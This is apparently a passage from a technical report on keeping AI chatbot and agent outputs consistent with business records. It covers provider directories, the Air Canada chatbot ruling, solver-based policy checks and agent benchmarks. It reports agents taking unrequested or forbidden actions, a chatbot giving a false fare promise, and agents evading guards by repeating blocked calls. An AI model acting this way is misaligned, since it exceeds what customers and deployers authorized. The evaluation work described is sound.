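How to handle a change depends on how fast the fact changes:

| Fact | When it changes | Where to enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
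| Diagnosis codes | On a date announced months ahead | A list for each period |
| Formulary | When the hospital approves or removes a drug | A compiled list, rebuilt after each change |
| License to show a video | On the end date in the contract | A date test at each request |
| Price | At any time | Software copies it from the database, and the model never writes it |
| Stock | With every sale | The transaction that places the order |

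For the facts in a compiled list, a version number limits the damage:

1. The source database raises its version number at every change.
2. The build program stores that number with the compiled list.
3. The software attaches the number to every output.
4. Before acting on an output, the software compares the number with the current version. If they differ, it looks up the chosen item again in the live database.
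5. If the list is older than a fixed limit, the software stops using it and alerts somebody.

Step 4 catches items that have disappeared but not items that were added too late for the model to choose them, so the deployer still needs frequent rebuilds.

OpenAI recommends automatically flagging any edit to a schema or the data definitions behind it, or automatically generating one from the other. This works for changes to code, such as a renamed field. When a product sells out, only the data changes, so neither method will detect it.

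### Directories that list the wrong doctors

A current record can also be wrong. US health insurers publish directories of the doctors, midwives and other providers in their networks. Patients generally have no coverage for out-of-network care, so an insurer might sensibly restrict a chatbot to names in its directory.

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published an audit of provider directories, *Inaccurate Medicaid Managed Care Provider Directories May Limit Enrollees’ Access*. It covered maternity care in five states under Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, which pays for over 40% of US births. The three insurers are the largest in Medicaid managed care. The figures come from Fierce Healthcare's *OIG report raises red flags about maternal health 'ghost networks' in Medicaid*.

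| Insurer | Listed providers who weren't in the network | In-network providers missing from the directory | In-network providers with wrong contact details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centene | 22% | 35% | 37% |
| UnitedHealthcare | 6% | 25% | 22% |
| Elevance | 4% | 11% | 41% |

If a chatbot picked 100 names at random from a directory with Centene's error rates, about 22 would be outside the network. A mask and a lookup afterwards would both allow all 100, because the mistakes are in the directory itself. The chatbot also couldn't name about a third of the correct providers.

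A directory is more useful for checking names that come from elsewhere. The auditors took their sample from separate lists that insurers send to state regulators. Becker's Payer Issues' *1 in 4 on maternal health managed Medicaid network lists* reports that the directories omitted 77% of the out-of-network providers in the sample and 22% of the in-network ones. Checking those lists against the directories would therefore catch 77% of the out-of-network providers and wrongly flag 22% of the in-network ones. The share wrongly flagged could be higher among all in-network providers, because the sample left out anyone missing from the insurers' lists.

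Those lists were worse than the directories. HHS OIG's companion report, *Inaccurate Medicaid Managed Care Network Lists May Compromise State Oversight* (2026), found that about a quarter of the listed providers said they weren't in the network. Almost half of the providers on the lists were absent from the same insurers' directories. An organization with two records of the same thing can easily check for such disagreements, but the comparison won't show which record is right. The auditors found out by asking the providers.

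### When a check blocks a correct answer

Wrong records also stop correct outputs, as when UniProt's ontology contradicted its own data. Suppose a hospital starts stocking drug EF-100 before anyone adds it to the formulary. The model can't write its code, and when a pharmacist types the code by hand, the lookup rejects it. The patient still needs the drug, so the pharmacist will probably work around the check, perhaps by ordering CD-500 and writing "actually EF-100" in the comment field. The order then passes with a false code, and anyone who later trains a model on past orders will teach it the same mistake.

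A better design lets authorized staff override the check for a single order if they give a reason, and reports each override to the person responsible for the formulary. If pharmacists override the check for EF-100 five times in a week, the formulary is probably wrong. Some checks, such as Utah's block on renewing controlled substances, should not allow overrides.

Each record needs an owner with the authority to change it and a deadline for responding. The owner is usually somebody in the pharmacy or the purchasing department, because the team that runs the model can't decide which drugs the hospital approves. The correction also has to go into the source. If an engineer adds EF-100 only to the compiled list, the next rebuild will delete it, and other programs that read the formulary will still reject the drug.

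US law now assigns this duty for one group of directories, those of private Medicare plans. *A more accurate Medicare Advantage provider directory on the way* (Henry, 2026) describes the REAL Health Providers Act. From 2028, the act requires these plans to verify most entries at least every 90 days, mark those they can't verify, remove departed providers within five business days, and audit their accuracy every year. From 2029, they must also publish their accuracy scores. CMS proposed detailed rules in October 2026 (Parduhn, 2026, *CMS proposes rule to clean up MA provider directories*).

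Even a plan that meets these deadlines will have some wrong entries. If 20% of providers leave each year at random times, a departure goes unnoticed for 45 days on average, and removing the entry takes about another week. About 2.8% of entries (20% × 52/365) would therefore be out of date at any moment. That would be much lower than Centene's 22%, provided the verification is accurate.

The Act doesn't cover the Medicaid directories in the audit. HHS OIG recommended that CMS help states hold those insurers accountable, and CMS agreed but hasn't yet done so. According to TechTarget's *OIG: Medicaid managed care provider directories have inaccuracies*, OIG also suggested using records of patient visits to find errors. A listed provider who hasn't treated any of the plan's patients for a year may have left, and one who treats them regularly but isn't listed may belong in the directory. A hospital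 could similarly compare its formulary with the drugs its pharmacy dispenses.

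## Can an output pass every record check and still do harm?

An output can pass every record check and still do harm. Most record checks apply to particular fields, and a model can make false statements in the text around them. The problem gets worse when a model acts as an agent, because a tool call can have valid arguments, refer to a real account and still be the wrong action.

### A real product and a false claim

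Suppose a shop's assistant recommends the kettle from the catalog at the start of this report:

```
{
  "item": 40817,
  "message": "This kettle costs $35, is in stock, and switches itself off if it boils dry."
}
```

A mask can guarantee that item 40817, a kettle, exists, but the "message" field accepts any text. The catalog can confirm the kettle's price and stock, but it has no entry on whether the kettle can safely boil dry. If the message wrongly says it can, a customer who believes it could start a fire. Spotify's podcast recommendations had a milder form of this problem, in which the episodes were real but the reasons given for recommending them were often untrue.

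*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows that one false sentence can cost a company money. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to an Air Canada page that said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for $1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree.

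Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was the difference in fares and the rest interest and fees.

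A check on fields would have passed the Air Canada chatbot's answer, since bereavement fares exist and the link led to the right page. Comparing the answer's meaning with the linked page could have caught the contradiction. But Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so nobody outside the company knows whether a model generated the false sentence or an employee wrote it in advance. If an employee wrote it, it was itself one of the airline's records. Software could still have found that the two records disagreed, but someone at the airline would have had to decide which was right, as with the insurers' directories.

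### Templates and claim checks

The strictest way to keep prose consistent with the records is to have ordinary software write it. The model picks a product and a template, such as `{name} costs {price}`, and the software fills the blanks from the database. MEDIC assembles its pharmacy directions in a similar way. But the model can still choose the wrong template. A mistake in a template is also repeated in every answer that uses it, so a template with Air Canada's 90-day promise would have misled every customer who asked. Templates also can't answer questions that nobody foresaw.

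A deployer that wants freer conversation can check each reply after the model writes it. Software splits the reply into claims, looks for a record that bears on each claim, and compares the two.

| Claim about the kettle | Catalog | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It costs $35 | Price: $35 | Confirmed |
| It is in stock | Stock: 12 | Confirmed |
| It switches itself off if it boils dry | No such field | Unknown |

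The third claim raises the same choice as a fact missing from a knowledge graph, which can be treated as unknown (the open-world reading) or false (the closed-world reading). A shop might reasonably block unknown claims about safety but tolerate unknown claims about style.

### Translating a policy into logic

Policies are harder to check than product facts, because the answer to a customer's question may depend on several rules at once. One approach is to translate both the policy and the model's answer into formal logic and let a solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, compare them. Amazon sells this on its Bedrock service as Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the method. Applied to Air Canada's policy, it would run roughly as follows:

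1. A language model splits the policy document into passages and translates each one into variables and rules. One rule might be `(=> travelCompleted (not mayClaimFare))`, meaning "if the travel is complete, the customer may not claim the fare".
2. Software merges variables that mean the same thing. The deployer's experts can then inspect, test and correct the rules, although they may skip this.
3. For each answer from the chatbot, three language models separately translate the conversation into premises (the facts of the case) and claims. Here the premise is `travelCompleted` and the claim is `mayClaimFare`.
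4. The software compares the three translations. By default, all three must agree before it gives a verdict.
5. The solver tests the claim against the premises and the rules.

The table shows the main results, with invented sentences that the solver would test against this one rule.

| Result | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules | "After your trip, you can't claim the fare." |
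| Invalid | The opposite follows | "After your trip, you can claim the fare." |
| Satisfiable | Neither follows | "Before your trip, you can claim the fare." |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other | "You have completed your trip and haven't completed it." |
| Ambiguous | The translations disagree | "You can claim the fare when you travel." |
| No translation | The policy has no variable for it | "We are sorry for your loss." |

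The chatbot's answer to Moffatt would have been invalid, and the software could have sent the violated rule back to the model and asked it to rewrite the answer.

A solver is most useful when rules interact. In an example by An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this isn't enough. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the visit costs $35.75. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using credits caps the discount at 25% but lowers the total to about $35.34. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", while two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

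### What Amazon's 99% measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the launch of Automated Reasoning checks. Three months later, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The developers' own paper describes the product's accuracy very differently.

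An and colleagues tested 563 answers to questions about policy documents, three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The check approved 179 answers, and 10 of those approvals were wrong. They define "soundness" as

1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A check that rejected every answer would score 100% on soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, and they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the check approved, which was only 14.9%. The check's ordinary accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

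Amazon ran other checks on the same answers. The next table shows catch rates and false-alarm rates calculated from the paper's counts. Any answer that a check didn't approve counts as flagged. RefChecker and MiniCheck compare claims with the source text, while SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between repeated answers.

| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Approvals that were wrong |
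| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Reasoning, three translations | 98.2% | 85.1% | 5.6% |
| Automated Reasoning, one translation | 95.2% | 72.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with thinking | 91.2% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 78.9% | 13.7% | 10.8% |
| RefChecker | 75.4% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| MiniCheck | 65.1% | 15.6% | 17.0% |

A flag from Amazon's check is weak evidence of an error, because the check flags correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. An approval is much stronger evidence that an answer is correct, because the check approves correct answers about eight times as often as wrong ones. If 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers were wrong, the check would approve about 136 answers at the measured rates, including about two wrong ones. The other 864 would have to be rewritten or passed to a person. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds.

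On policies from six businesses, rewriting answers over three rounds of feedback from the solver raised the share approved from 9% to 46%. But the solver also checked the rewritten answers, so the increase doesn't show how many were correct.

Outsiders can't repeat the main test because its data set isn't public. The test's wrong answers also came from mechanical changes, such as removing a condition or reversing a claim. A check may perform differently on a model's real mistakes than on these answers, as with the planted errors in the UniProt study.

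The test also used policies that no person had corrected, so its results probably understate what a careful deployer could achieve. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review raised recall from 25.0% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to zero. But that test included only 18 wrong answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be around 15%. The reviewers had also already seen most of the test questions.

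### Errors in translation

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the solver's step mathematically sound but warns that the earlier translation step may contain errors. If a variable is described only as "how long the employee has worked", a model may translate "2 years" as 2 when the rule counts months. A "valid" result also covers only the parts of the text that the software could translate. In Amazon's example, the check might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", because the policy has no variable for fake notes. The result should list the note as untranslated, so the deployer's software has to read that list as well as the verdict.

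Sometimes the policy itself is unclear. Moffatt first applied for the refund on November 17, after the outbound flight but a day before the return flight. The rule that the tribunal cites doesn't settle whether two one-way tickets count as one trip, so it's unclear whether the travel was complete, and three models could easily produce the same questionable reading. Reviewers of Ryanair's policy found it similarly unclear whether a passenger whose flight left five hours late could take the flight and still get a refund.

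A wrong translation can also give the expected verdict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examined 950 translations of logic problems by language models. In 260 of them, the solver returned the same verdict as for a reference translation even though the meanings differed, for instance because a model had written "less than" for "greater than". The paper also measured how often different checks rank a faithful translation above an unfaithful one, where guessing would score 50%. A vote among five translations scored 86%, so agreement between translations is useful evidence but far from proof. A model that the researchers trained for this purpose scored 96%.

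*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes translating the logic back into ordinary language and then into logic again, to check whether the meaning stays the same. In the test by Singh and colleagues, a check of this type scored only 58%, perhaps because a misreading can pass through both translations unchanged.

Clearer wording helps even without a solver. *PolicyGuard* (2026) had models judge whether confidentiality agreements complied with a company's policy. Accuracy was 76.1% with the policy alone, 83.0% with the policy and a plain-language summary, and 84.4% with the policy and a more precisely worded rule.

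### Valid calls that do the wrong thing

Strict schemas for tool arguments prevent malformed calls, but most bad arguments are well-formed. *Agent Seer* (2026) generates test scenarios from descriptions of software tools and sorts the faulty arguments by their main fault. It found 223 with an inaccurate value, 35 with the wrong format and 31 with the wrong type.

An agent can use accurate values in an action it shouldn't take. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists violations to look for in customer service, such as refunding more than the customer paid, cancelling something the customer didn't ask to cancel, or opening an account for a caller who has given only a name. Software can catch the first by comparing two numbers. Catching the second requires checking the conversation, and catching the third requires checking what the agent did earlier.

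The most widely used tests of such behavior are τ-bench and its successors, from Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. One model plays the agent and another plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that change a database. The main score depends on whether the database ends up in the right state. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, split the tasks into those where the agent must refuse a forbidden change and those where it must make a permitted one. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed correctly in all four attempts with no guard, with a separate model that checks each proposed change, and with a guide that tracks the whole procedure.

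| Tasks | No guard | Check on each change | Guide through the procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, refuse | 75.0 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Airline, act | 19.2 | 19.2 | 34.6 |
| Retail, refuse | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Retail, act | 57.9 | 58.9 | 59.8 |
| Telecom, refuse | 44.2 | 48.8 | 72.1 |
| Telecom, act | 4.2 | 2.8 | 54.9 |

Checking each change eliminated the failures to refuse in the airline tasks but did not help with the permitted changes. In the telecom tasks, much of the work is guiding customers through steps on their own phones. An agent can skip one of these steps without proposing a change to the database, so the check never runs. Kang and colleagues prove more generally that a check triggered by certain actions can keep an agent to the procedure only if every possible first mistake happens at one of those actions.

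Newer models do better but still fail some tasks. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed 74.6% of the telecom tasks in all three attempts, and 82.5% with a gate that checked its proposals. The gate uses ordinary code to test facts from the database, such as dates and amounts, and a separate model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation. It also checks for troubleshooting steps that the agent skipped before giving up, which may explain much of the gain. That check was switched off for the airline tasks, where the share completed in all three attempts rose with the gate for four of six models and fell for the other two.

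Scores fall sharply when the policies are harder. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, a banking test from March 2026, has 698 documents of product details and internal procedures. The best first-try score was 25.5% at launch and later reached 37.4% with GPT-5.5, at a time when leading models regularly passed 80% on the older tests. Models released since then may do better. At launch, giving the agent the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%, so finding them was not the main difficulty. Many models took the right actions and then added others that nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement, though each extra call was presumably valid by itself.

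These scores can understate policy violations, because an agent can break a rule and still leave the database in the right state. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, therefore check the sequence of calls. In their example, a company requires staff to look in its own inventory before ordering equipment. A purchase order for a monitor that is already in the warehouse breaks the policy, even if its product number is correct. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabeled runs of a newer τ-bench version for policy violations and found that 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B contained at least one. Both models are small, and stronger ones would probably break fewer rules.

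Benchmarks have faulty records too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the test marked it wrong because the expected answer, $1,628, included the cancelled flights.

### Permissions, spending limits and approvals

The experimental guards for agents eventually stop blocking changes. The gate in *Think Before You Act* can reject a proposed change twice, but it doesn't check the next proposal. Kang and colleagues' guide stops the first unauthorized change after each customer message, but an agent can ignore the guidance and make the change by immediately repeating the call. By contrast, if an organization's existing access controls bar the agent's account from opening other customers' orders, the agent can't open them by repeating or rewording the call.

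Suppose a customer wants to exchange a $40 toaster bought 20 days ago (order 7). Every call in the table matches the tool's schema and refers to a real order.

| Agent's call | Limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund $400 for order 7 | No refund above the price paid | Blocked |
| Refund $40 for order 8, another customer's | Access only to this customer's orders | Blocked |
| Refund $25 for order 5, bought 45 days ago | Manager's approval after 30 days | Held for the manager |
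| Refund $40 for order 7 | None applies | Goes through, though the customer wanted an exchange |

Permissions work only if they match what the organization intends, and administrators often can't tell whether they do. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to access rules for cloud systems. On the hardest task, reviewers were right 39% of the time unaided and 93% of the time with a tool that summarized which requests the rules allowed. The right to supply or change a schema also needs protection, because researchers have found that schemas can be misused to weaken a model's safeguards.

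A spending limit caps the damage but doesn't improve the agent's individual decisions. If the shop allows at most $50 per refund and $2,000 a day, a malfunctioning agent can pay out at most $2,000 a day in wrong refunds. The per-refund limit wouldn't be enough alone, since the agent could make hundreds of small refunds or split a $180 refund into four of $45. The daily limit also blocks legitimate refunds once the agent reaches it.

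How well an approval step works depends on what the approver sees. A manager who sees only "refund $40, order 7" can't tell that the customer wanted an exchange. If the screen shows the agent's summary of the conversation, the manager is relying on unchecked prose again, much as the physicians in Utah's pilot relied on the information the AI had gathered. Showing the exact call with the customer's own words is safer. The number of approvals also matters, because 300 a day at one minute each take five hours, and a hurried manager may start approving everything.

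The customer can approve some actions instead. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* gave agents a tool that records the customer's permission as structured data. Software can then compare each call with that permission and block any call the customer didn't confirm. A confirmation screen showing "Refund $40 for order 7, no exchange" would probably have stopped the last call in the table.

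A fraudulent caller will confirm a transfer out of somebody else's account, and if the caller has passed the identity check, the permissions will allow it. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents against such callers. The right response in these tests may be to refuse, to pass the case to a person or to leave a fraud control in place, even when the account is real and the caller agrees to every step.
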